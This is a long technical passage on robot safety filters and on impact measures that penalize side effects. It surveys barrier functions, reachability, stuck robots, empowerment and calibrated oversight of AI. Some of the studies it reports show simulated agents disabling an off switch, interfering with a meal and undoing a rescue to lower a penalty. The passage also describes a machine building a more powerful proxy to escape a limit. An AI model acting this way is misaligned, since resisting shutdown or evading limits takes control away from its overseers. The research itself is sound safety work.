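A visitor who keeps walking toward the robot will come closer than every distance in the last column. If the robot cannot reverse, d − 1.0 is therefore not a control barrier function, and the hospital needs a different rule, such as passive safety, which a stationary robot always satisfies.

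The bottom row has another fault. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.81 metres to stop from 1.8 metres per second, but it has only 0.6 metres before it breaks the rule. The example assumed that the robot could change speed instantly. On a real robot the command is closer to an acceleration, which does not appear in the rate of change of the distance, so the condition does not limit the command. One remedy is to subtract the braking distance from the margin, h = d − 1.0 − v²/2b. At 1.6 metres from a still visitor, this margin reaches zero at 1.55 metres per second.

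### When no command satisfies the condition

If no permitted command satisfies the condition, the optimisation has no solution and the filter returns no command. Derajić explains that, in practice, engineers let the filter violate the condition by an amount ς, called the slack, and add a penalty on the slack. The filter then minimises ½‖u − u₀‖² + ϱς², where ϱ is the weight of the penalty.

The weight can determine whether the robot stops. In the example of the approaching visitor, suppose the planner proposes 1.0 metre per second. With a weight of 10, the robot stands still and the slack is 0.9. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty on slack is smaller, so the filter accepts more of it and the robot drives towards the visitor at 0.68 metres per second.

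The robot may violate the condition slightly even when it could meet it. With the visitor standing still and a penalty weight of 10, the filter allows 0.62 metres per second instead of 0.60. The guarantee holds only while the slack is zero, so an auditor needs the penalty weight and a log of the slack at every step. A hospital can't tell from a certificate saying only that the robot "uses a control barrier function" whether the filter was meeting the condition or violating it and incurring the penalty.

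### Computing the largest safe set

A valid h is much harder to write down for a crowded ward than for a wall. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes one from a model. Let c(x) be the margin by which a state is allowed, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The method calculates V(x), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the system starts at x, the controller acts to keep that minimum as large as possible, and everything outside its control acts to make it as small as possible. It assumes that the other parties can react to each command but cannot anticipate it. The maximal safe set consists of the states where V(x) ≥ 0.

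For the robot driving towards a wall, V = p − v²/2b, the distance minus the braking distance. In harder cases, a program lays a grid over the state variables, stores c at every grid point and works backwards through time. Each step of length Δt replaces the stored value with

min(V + Δt·H, c), where H = max over commands u, min over disturbances w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

The function f gives the direction the state moves, so H is the fastest rise in V that the controller can guarantee under the worst disturbance. The program repeats the step until the values stop changing.

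The calculation can show that a rule is impossible. Suppose the robot can neither reverse nor turn round, and a visitor may keep walking towards it. Then V is negative at every distance, so the maximal safe set for "never within one metre of a person" is empty.

The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. A model containing the visitor's position relative to the robot and the robot's heading and speed needs 100 million grid points, at 100 for each variable. Adding the visitor's heading and speed raises this to a trillion. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables and says that even small problems take seconds to minutes. The result also holds only for the obstacles included in the calculation, so a trolley parked in the corridor afterwards makes it out of date.

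| | Control barrier function written by hand | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer supplies | A function h and an argument that it is valid | A model, the machine's limits and the allowed states |
| Safe set | Often smaller than the maximal one | The maximal one, for that model |
| Work for each command | One small optimisation | Looking up a stored value and its slope |
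| When the filter steps in | Gradually, as the margin shrinks | Near the boundary |
| Main obstacle | Finding a valid h | Computing time and memory |

The two methods can also be combined, with V as a candidate for h. Wherever V has a well-defined slope inside the maximal safe set, some command can stop it from falling, so V satisfies the barrier condition with any gain. But V often has kinks, where the slope is undefined, so it does not automatically qualify.

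*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grid for machines with linear dynamics and convex limits. It starts from a convex safe set that standard methods can compute, and defines the barrier function h as 1 minus the factor by which the set must be scaled to put the current state on its edge. The filter requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − s) times its current value, so s, a number between 0 and 1, sets how early the filter acts.

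In a water tank whose level must stay between 2 and 6 metres, h is 0.25 at 5.5 metres. With s = 1, the level may rise to 6.0 metres in one step, but with s = 0.2 it may rise only to 5.6. On an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, the filter took at most 28.04 microseconds. The method suits motors and tanks better than corridors because the space around a visitor is not convex. A straight line from one side of the visitor to the other passes through him.

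### Robots that obey the rule and get stuck

Suppose the visitor stands exactly between the robot and the ward, and the planner's command is always to drive straight to the ward. As the robot approaches the visitor, the filter reduces its forward speed more and more. The robot stops one metre from the visitor and stays there.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out where such resting points occur. They considered controllers that, without a filter, would reach their goal from any starting point. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, with the filter measuring changes to the command as ordinary distance, the unwanted resting points x are those where

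h(x) = 0 and u₀(x) = δ∇h(x) for some δ < 0.

At these points, the robot is on the boundary of the safe set and the planner's command would drive it straight out. The location of the points depends on the safe set, not on the gain or on which function h describes the set, so an engineer cannot remove them by tuning the gain.

If a system has two state variables and the unsafe region is bounded, like a circle around a visitor, the number of unwanted resting points is odd, so there is always at least one. More than half are saddle points. A robot reaches these only along certain paths, and a small disturbance sends it round the obstacle. The others are stable and attract the robot from an area around them. Mestres and colleagues give an example of a non-convex unsafe region where stable resting points exist for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal. In a hospital, a bed and two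 trolleys could form a similar pocket. The resting points can also form a continuous curve.

A filter can also make a system circle forever or drift away without limit. Mestres and colleagues found filter settings that keep the motion bounded under mild assumptions and, for systems with two state variables, settings that rule out endless circling. These settings do not remove the resting points, so a robot may still get stuck.

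In all these cases, as in the hallway standoffs at Changi General Hospital, the robot obeys the distance rule but may never deliver the medicine. A planner that looks for another route usually solves this, but the filter's proof does not cover the planner.

### Staying a metre away while falling over

Choi and colleagues describe a more dangerous failure, in which h stays positive while another part of the state grows without limit. This can happen when the command affects h through only some of the state variables. The barrier condition does not protect the remaining variables, which form the *internal state*.

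When a robot that balances on two wheels leans towards a visitor, it has to drive its wheels towards him to catch itself. A filter that measures the distance from the wheels to the visitor blocks that movement, so the body topples towards him while the wheels stay a metre away.

Control theorists have long used *minimum phase conditions* to determine whether the internal state settles when a controller holds a measured quantity at zero. Choi and colleagues adapt them to filters. A filter only has to keep h from going negative, so it may raise h freely but lower it only at a limited rate. The adapted conditions therefore require that pushes in one direction alone can stabilise the internal state. The balancing robot at the one-metre limit fails this test because it can correct a lean away from the visitor but not one towards him.

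One of the theorems requires a sufficiently high gain as well as the other conditions, but a robot with weak brakes may need a low gain. Choi and colleagues conclude that designers have to address the stability of the internal state together with the barrier condition. In practice, a hospital buying a robot needs to know which state variables h leaves out and what happens to them while the filter is active.

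### Safe sets made from what the sensors detect

Nobody can write h in advance for a corridor where people keep moving the furniture. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, compute it from a map that marks each spot as occupied or free. They set h to zero on the edges of the obstacles and, in the free space between them, solve Poisson's equation:

Δh = f, with f < 0 everywhere.

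Δ adds up the curvature of h in each direction. The solution resembles a rubber sheet pinned along the obstacle edges and pushed up everywhere else, so it is smooth and positive in free space.

The distance to the nearest obstacle would be a simpler choice for h, but it has sharp ridges wherever a different obstacle becomes the nearest. In simulations, those ridges made the filtered motion oscillate, which did not happen with the Poisson function. Engineers can also choose how steep the Poisson function is at each obstacle, which helped the simulated robot avoid getting stuck.

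In the experiments, a fixed camera covered a 3-by-3-metre area, and an image-recognition model separated obstacles from floor. A graphics processor solved the equation in 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds, but the whole chain from image to filter updated only about ten times a second. A visitor walking at 1.6 metres per second moves about 16 centimetres between updates. The filter estimates how fast the map is changing by comparing its last two versions.

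A four-legged robot walked to its goal from three starting points without leaving the safe set. It also stayed inside while people rearranged a desk chair and a box around it. A humanoid robot avoided collisions with a moving obstacle but briefly left the safe set because it was slow to follow the speeds the filter commanded. The filter modeled both robots as points that can change velocity instantly, which was nearly true of the quadruped and less so of the humanoid. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, so the tests provide little evidence of how the filter would work on a robot that relies on its own sensors in a corridor.

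Bahati and colleagues account for the shape of the obstacles and use a simple model of motion. Derajić accounts for more of the robot's dynamics by solving Hamilton–Jacobi problems for many sample environments in advance and training neural networks to reproduce the solutions. During operation, the network takes the current map or the positions of moving obstacles and outputs a value function in time for the next command.

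A network makes errors, and an error near the boundary could label a dangerous state as safe. Part of the danger disappears if the network learns only a correction. The predicted value is

V = c − r, with r ≥ 0,

where the program calculates the margin c directly from the map and the network supplies r. For the wall, r is the braking distance. However wrong r is, V cannot be positive inside a mapped obstacle. If r is too small, however, the robot may still count as safe when it is already too close to stop. Derajić is explicit that this second property rests on experiments and not on proof.

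Four of the dissertation's five methods still need grid solutions for training. The fifth instead searches over extreme commands, such as full braking combined with full steering. This works because the best evasive command is always one of these in the models the method covers. The method produced barrier candidates for systems with up to 13 state variables, including a four-rotor flying robot. In simulations and in tests on ground and flying robots, the learned methods avoided collisions better than filters and planners based on geometry or hand-written barriers, especially among moving obstacles.

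Some collisions remained, including ones with pedestrians who changed speed or direction, because the prediction was based on constant velocity. In other failures, the robot drove into a dead end it could not yet see, or an obstacle appeared at close range from behind something else.

No filter can prevent the last failure. Derajić has to assume that the robot is never in a state from which it could not avoid an obstacle its sensors have yet to detect. This assumption limits the robot's speed and requires enough sensor range. As in passive orientation safety, the robot has to be able to stop inside the area it can see, and it needs to see farther if something round the corner might be coming towards it. A new observation can also shrink the safe set so suddenly that the robot is left outside it, and no condition that the filter enforced on the old map prevents this.

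### Correcting a learned robot policy

A *robotics foundation model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "find an alarm clock" into movements. At each step, some of these models assign a probability to every move on a fixed list and pick one at random according to those probabilities. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) presents a way to force such a model to obey a rule written in signal temporal logic without retraining it.

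The method starts with a backup policy designed only to satisfy the rule. Before each move, a program simulates the robot making each candidate move and then following the backup policy until the rule's time limit. If the simulated trace violates the rule, the program sets that move's probability to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. Suppose the model gives four moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first would take the robot too far from its charger to return in time. The new probabilities are 0, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Among all distributions that use only acceptable moves, this one is closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

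The method can enforce deadlines because it simulates to the end of the rule. An earlier method, SafeDec, looks only one step ahead, which is enough to enforce "never enter the bedroom" but not "reach the charger within 150 steps".

The tests took place in simulated homes. One rule required the robot to visit three regions in any order within 180 steps and avoid two forbidden regions while the model searched for a laptop. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop in 200 runs for each combination of model and backup policy.

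| Model | Unmodified (%) | With the first backup policy (%) | With the second backup policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer | 100 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

The robot obeyed the rule in every run with either backup policy and in none without one. The failures are unsurprising because the models had no information about the three regions. SPOC's performance fell the most, probably because it learned only by imitating good routes and does poorly once the filter has pushed it off them. The choice of backup policy also affected performance, since a more cautious one leaves the model fewer moves.

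The perfect score follows from a proof that the robot will comply if it moves exactly as the simulation predicts and the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the start. The homes were static, and the program had the floor plan and the large obstacles. If a real robot slips and no acceptable move remains, the program switches to the backup policy, but compliance is no longer guaranteed. The method is well suited to keeping a robot out of a patient's room, but keeping it away from the patient would also require predicting where the patient will walk.

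### Ownership, consent and slow effects

Filters work best on quantities that change gradually and that the machine can measure, such as distance. Ownership does not change gradually, and the machine cannot measure it. The map that Bahati and colleagues use records only whether a spot is occupied, so a filter built on it cannot account for whose parcel is in the way. An engineer could leave the hospital's property off the map of obstacles, but the filter would then depend on a property register and on a camera that can match objects to the register's entries.

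Consent is hard for a filter to handle because it can change in an instant. When the visitor says that the robot may push his parcel aside, the safe set grows, which does no harm. If he changes his mind halfway through the push, the safe set shrinks at once and the robot is already outside it. When the constraint is a distance, the filter can begin braking as the margin falls, but permission switches from yes to no with no gradual change to react to. The engineer can only limit the damage, for example by having the robot push slowly enough to stop within a centimetre.

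Slow effects are less of a problem in principle, since Hamilton–Jacobi reachability covers all future time. Suppose morning demand in the water district exceeds what the pumps can supply by 50 cubic metres an hour for four hours. The tank must then hold at least 200 cubic metres above its minimum when the peak begins, even though the pressure at the clinic is still normal. This reserve serves the same purpose as the robot's braking distance, and a filter can protect it.

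To calculate the reserve, however, an engineer has to know that the tank, the demand and the clinic belong in the model. Every further zone of pipes also adds variables, and ten zones with 20 grid points each make about ten trillion combinations. A longer horizon does not help if the engineer has left a consequence out of the model, such as a parcel ending up in front of a fire door.

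## Measuring side effects nobody listed

A hospital can write a rule to protect a fire door once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can foresee everything a robot might block, break or carry off. Researchers have therefore tried to penalize change in general, so that the designer doesn't have to list every object the robot should leave alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a first test in which a machine has a simple goal, such as moving a block, in a room full of vases, and researchers see whether it learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

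Most of this work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An *impact measure* is a number for how much an action changes the world, and the machine loses reward in proportion to it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward for each step as

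r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the machine has brought about, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state to compare it with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and the weight β sets how much that deviation counts. The designer chooses the baseline and the function d separately, and the two choices cause different kinds of failure.

The machine can still make changes that the task requires. In an example from the same paper, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but a shortcut through a vase saves too few steps to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

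### The cost of a broken vase

Let R(x; y) be 1 if the machine can get from state x to state y in any number of steps, and 0 otherwise. A simple choice for d is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), which gives a penalty of 1 whenever the machine can no longer return to the baseline. This penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so it gives a machine that has to break something no incentive to limit the damage.

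*Relative reachability* counts how many states the machine has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where x runs over all the states in the set S, and |S| is their number. Suppose a room has only four states: the robot is on the left or the right, and the vase is whole or broken. The robot can cross the room freely and can break the vase from either side, but it cannot mend it. The baseline is "left, whole". The table shows R from the baseline and after each of two actions.

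| Current state | left, whole | right, whole | left, broken | right, broken | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (left, whole) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After moving (right, whole) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After breaking the vase (left, broken) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Moving costs nothing because the robot can move back. Breaking the vase removes two of the four states, so it costs 2/4 = 0.5.

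A discounted version also penalizes changes that take time to undo. It replaces R with γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is a little less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.05 for moving and about 0.48 for breaking the vase.

The relative reachability penalty grows more and more slowly as damage increases. If the room contains many vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. A robot that has broken nine vases therefore has little reason to spare the tenth.

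### Goals instead of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the machine a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue but must remain about equally able to achieve. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the machine could expect for goal i, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing,

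penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The machine's reward for the action is then

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)/scale(s), where scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R(s, a) is the task reward and λ has the same role as β. Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase and polishing the floor, and their values are 0.9 and 0.8 (invented numbers) if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase lowers them to 0 and 0.6. The penalty is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and the scale is 1.7, so the scaled penalty is about 0.65. Multiplying every value by ten would leave the scaled penalty unchanged, which is the purpose of the scale.

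Designers don't have to guess the right goals exactly. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals made the machine cautious. They attribute this to correlation between goals, since an accident that ruins one usually affects many others.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Penalizing gains discourages a machine from disabling its off switch. A machine can achieve nothing after it is switched off, so disabling the switch when someone is about to use it increases the machine's abilities, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, machines that compared themselves with doing nothing from the start disabled the switch if they were penalized only for losses, and left it alone if they were penalized for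 every difference. The drawback is that penalizing gains also gives the machine a reason to avoid improving things.

### A meal and a rescued vase

A penalty that uses the *starting-state baseline* compares the world with its state when the machine began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The machine has to reach a certain square, and touching the dish on the way neither helps nor delays it. The world can never return to its starting state once the person has eaten the dish, so the penalty gives the machine an incentive to interfere, and the machine takes the dish off the belt to lower its penalty.

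The *inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the machine had done nothing from the start. It resembles the purge in computer security, which deletes one party's actions and compares the results. The person would eat the sushi even if the machine did nothing, so the machine leaves the dish alone.

But this baseline fails another test, in which the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The machine earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. If it had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The machine therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back. Undoing one's own effects to lower the penalty is called *offsetting*.

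Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which replaces only the machine's latest action with doing nothing. Each action incurs a penalty once, at the same time as the machine receives the reward. When the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, and putting it back would add another penalty.

The table shows the main results from Krakovna and colleagues. In the third test, the machine has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where the box is stuck for good, or to the side, where the machine can still move it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced this test.

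| Test | Measure of deviation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | Unreachability | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Meal | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Vase | Relative reachability, no discount, losses only | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Vase | Relative reachability, discounted | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase | Attainable utility, all changes | Passed | Failed | Passed |
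| Box | Unreachability | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Box | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Unreachability passes the meal test with the starting-state baseline only because its penalty has no influence on what the machine does. The world cannot return to its starting state whatever the machine does, so the penalty is always 1. Relative reachability without a discount passes the vase test under the inaction baseline because lifting the vase off is reversible and incurs no penalty, so the machine has no penalty to offset.

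Relative reachability and attainable utility therefore pass all three tests with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also passes all three with the inaction baseline if it penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues' full method passed all five tests in a similar set. Their version of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt tests. They expect it to pass both if it uses their baseline and also penalizes gains.

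A machine with no penalty did well in two of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, scoring 0.8 with the meal and 0.98 with the vase on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. The penalty therefore caused the stolen meal and the sabotaged rescue. A penalty did help in the box test, where the machine without one scored 0.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a general test for this kind of fault. Set the reward for the task to zero, so that only the reward or penalty for side effects remains, and let W_π(s₀) be the total that the machine expects from the start if it follows policy π. If π′ is the default policy, such as doing nothing, there is an incentive to interfere whenever some π satisfies

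W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀).

A machine without a task then scores higher by interfering than by doing nothing. In a small enough simulation, an engineer can search for a policy that does this before building anything. The paper proves that its own method, which rewards the ability to complete possible future tasks, creates no incentive to interfere if the world is deterministic and the method uses the inaction baseline.

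### Damage that comes later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If a machine puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, doing nothing from the previous step would also have led to a broken vase, so the machine is never penalized. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline, then compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 version adds up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight, so that it doesn't miss damage after a cut-off.

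Even with rollouts, a robot may have no reason to prevent damage that its earlier action will cause. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so closing the door would not reduce the penalty, and the robot leaves it open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline, which gives the robot a reason to close the door but also restores the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

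Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why neither baseline suits both cases. The robot should undo opening the door, which was only a means to the task, but not saving the vase, which was the task's purpose. One could keep rewarding the robot as long as the vase stays whole, but that would give it a reason to resist being switched off, and a large reward might outweigh other damage. They suggest using a causal graph to work out which later states result from reaching the goal. The robot would leave those alone and could undo everything else. They don't yet have a version for tasks without a distinct goal.

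*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a compromise in which the machine compares a whole plan with doing nothing over a short period. A robot using this method closes the door behind it but doesn't try to reverse a change from last month that people now rely on. Someone still has to choose the length of the period, and the method doesn't penalize damage that occurs after it ends. All of these methods also treat doing nothing as a harmless default, although doing nothing is dangerous for a car on a bend.

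A rollout also wrongly assumes that the machine stops acting after its next move. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot could then never plan a jump, because the simulated robot would take off and do nothing about landing. They want rollouts that continue with the robot's actual plan.

### Whose options

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure only what the machine can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of attainable utility preservation and the future-task method. The robot that blocked the curb cut in Pittsburgh shows why it matters. The robot could drive away at any time, so undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize it for parking there unless something irreversible happens to the wheelchair user in the meantime.

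A person-centred measure looks at what the wheelchair user can do. The most common one is *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry about what happens next:

E(z) = max over ω of I(z′; u | z).

Here z is the person's current situation, u the person's action, z′ the situation that follows, and ω a way of choosing actions at random. I is the mutual information used earlier to measure infiltration. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Suppose the wheelchair user could go up the ramp, wait in the road or turn back. Their empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With the robot on the ramp, only two outcomes remain, and empowerment falls to 1 bit.

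Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, an essay by a researcher at the University of Hertfordshire, argues that preserving empowerment handles cases that fixed rules get wrong. A robot that does this would normally avoid pushing people but could push someone out of the way of a falling object, because a serious injury would take away far more of the person's options than the push would. The essay concedes that making the idea work on any robot remains very difficult.

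van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used empowerment to train a simulated robot that moves among five people. The robot earned reward for reaching its goal safely and for keeping the people around it empowered. Computing empowerment exactly would require integrating over all future states, so neural networks estimated a lower bound. The table compares this robot with SARL, a strong rival method, and with a robot that people could not see and therefore never made way for.

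| Robot | People's travel time (s) | Robot's travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible to people | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| SARL | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Trained with empowerment | 9.1 | 10.9 |

People reached their goals as quickly around the empowerment-trained robot as around an invisible one, which they did not react to. The SARL robot had learned that people would get out of its way. Comparing a robot with an invisible one is a useful test of interference, and a hospital could approximate it by timing visitors with and without robots in the corridor. In a separate test, 30 volunteers each steered one simulated person and rated the empowerment-trained robot as more social than robots using the rival methods.

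Empowerment measures how many outcomes people can bring about but ignores which ones. Krakovna and colleagues note that it can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. A robot that blocked a visitor's way to the pharmacy but unlocked a broom cupboard could leave the visitor's empowerment unchanged and so incur no penalty. Relative reachability would register the loss of the pharmacy if computed from the visitor's possible actions instead of the robot's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that empowerment also leaves out people's limited rationality, whether they achieve their goals, and how to combine the scores of several people. The last omission matters in any crowded place. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines assistants that increase one person's empowerment at someone else's expense.

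A variant that is easier to compute, *effective empowerment*, uses the actions people actually take instead of the best possible mix. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase it. However, this measure can miss interference. If a patient always turns left at a junction, the choice carries no information, so a robot can block the right-hand corridor without lowering the patient's effective empowerment, even though the patient might need that corridor in a fire.

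Measures of the machine's own abilities have another loophole. Naiff and Goel explain that a machine forbidden to become more powerful can build a second, more powerful machine or persuade a person to act for it. A measure of the state of the world would still detect what the second machine or the person did.

### From a price to a limit

A penalty in a reward function sets a price and forbids nothing. Suppose the robot's reward counts the minutes it saves and β is 10. Breaking the vase in the four-state room costs 10 × 0.5 = 5 minutes' worth of reward, so the robot will break it to save six minutes. A rule that a monitor can check needs a threshold δ:

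G (d(s; s′) ≤ δ).

With δ = 0.1, the robot may move but may not break the vase. If the task is to crack an egg in a room with one vase, the limit has to be higher, because cracking the egg alone scores 0.5. Breaking the vase as well brings the total to 0.75, so a limit of 0.5 on the total lets the robot crack the egg but not also break the vase, provided that the inaction baseline adds the effects together. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot could break the vase in a separate step that scores 0.25 and stay within the limit at every step.

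The threshold is meaningful only with the list of states, the baseline, the discount and the world model. An auditor with a log of the robot's movements can't calculate d without them, because the log doesn't record what would have happened otherwise. The specification has to fix them in advance, or the operator can choose a more favorable baseline afterwards.

Engineers often set the penalty's weight by starting high, where the machine does nothing, and lowering it until the machine starts doing its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very small, so lowering the weight in fixed steps may skip that range and take the machine from useless to harmful. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated tests for side effects, the penalty almost always made the machine worse at its task, and no single weight was clearly best.

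### Calibrating the violation rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight during operation to reach a chosen rate of violations. Several *overseers*, which can be any programs that give actions a score, rate each possible action a. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious default action a₀:

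Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The machine takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own preference. Afterwards it learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, or something in between, and updates the weight:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the target rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel the effect of one violation.

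The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The average loss so far exceeds α by exactly the total rise in λ divided by η times the number of actions. But λ cannot rise indefinitely. Above some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the machine always takes the default action, which by assumption causes no loss. After n actions, therefore,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

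where λ₀ is the starting weight. If λ̄ − λ₀ = 1 in the example, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks, in which some of the proposed solutions were deliberately unacceptable, and on a text-based adventure game with ethical choices. Weaker AI models oversaw a stronger one.

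| Target violation rate (%) | Programming tasks (%) | Adventure game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| 15 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| No limit | 55.0 | 21.5 |

The rates came close to their targets, though 100 moves of the game were probably too few to reach 5%. The share of programming tasks solved fell from 29.0% without a limit to 14.3% at the 5% target. In the game, the 15% target did not reduce reward.

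For a robot, the choice of unit for the violation rate is critical. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and keeps to a violation rate of 1% per decision may still commit 360 violations an hour. Overman and Bayati say the method does not suit very rare catastrophes, since it controls only a long-run average. The method also learns from violations, so it cannot prevent the first one.

The method also assumes that somebody notices violations. Delayed reports weaken the bound only temporarily, and random errors average out, but a judge who consistently overlooks one kind of damage can cause a lasting error. Noticing violations still requires less of people than listing them all in advance, because a nurse can report a broken vase that no engineer thought of. The overseers' scores must also change in response to the damage, because no weight will exclude a harmful action that gets exactly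 the same scores as the default.

### What counts as a change

Every impact measure depends on the choice of state variables. If the description of the four-state room leaves out the vase, breaking it carries no penalty. Adding detail also changes the penalty. Suppose the robot can move the intact vase between three places, while the broken vase counts as a single state. The room now has eight states, and breaking the vase removes six of them, so the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.75 although the damage is the same. If an engineer describes the furniture in more detail than the patients, the measure therefore gives the furniture more weight.

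Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller has to limit the mass of its waste. Some reactions produce a lot of harmless oxygen, while others produce a little poison. The controller chooses the poison, which has less mass. No value of λ corrects this, because a high one only shuts the plant down. Naiff and Goel describe a more extreme case from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine that measures impact by displaced mass might calculate that its actions will slightly shift the planets over a billion years. Compared with that shift, the death of every human being would hardly count.

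Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which the machine could learn from human feedback. This works, but it brings back part of the list that impact measures were meant to replace. Naiff and Goel reply that people agree more readily about whether an event is a big change than about whether it is good. A machine could treat an action as high-impact if *anyone* would, and mistakes on the cautious side would only reduce performance somewhat. That seems right for disasters but is less convincing for a parcel in a corridor, where almost any movement matters to somebody.

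Small actions can also have large effects. A robot that drives down a corridor disturbs the air, which in principle changes next month's weather. As the robot's predictions improve, every action appears to change more, until only doing nothing seems acceptable. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures. The robot's movement barely changes the chance of a storm, so the weather would not count as a side effect, but a vase that the robot will almost certainly break would. They knew of no working version of this proposal when they wrote.

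### From grid worlds to real robots

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. The four-state room has 16 pairs, while the 100-million-point grid used in the safe-set calculation for one visitor and one robot would have 10 quadrillion. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical beyond simple grid worlds and propose using a sample of representative states. Attainable utility preservation needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal, so it should scale better, but a small sample of goals can miss damage that affects none of them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended that method to larger simulated worlds and mentions physical robots as a possible later use. It also warns developers against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

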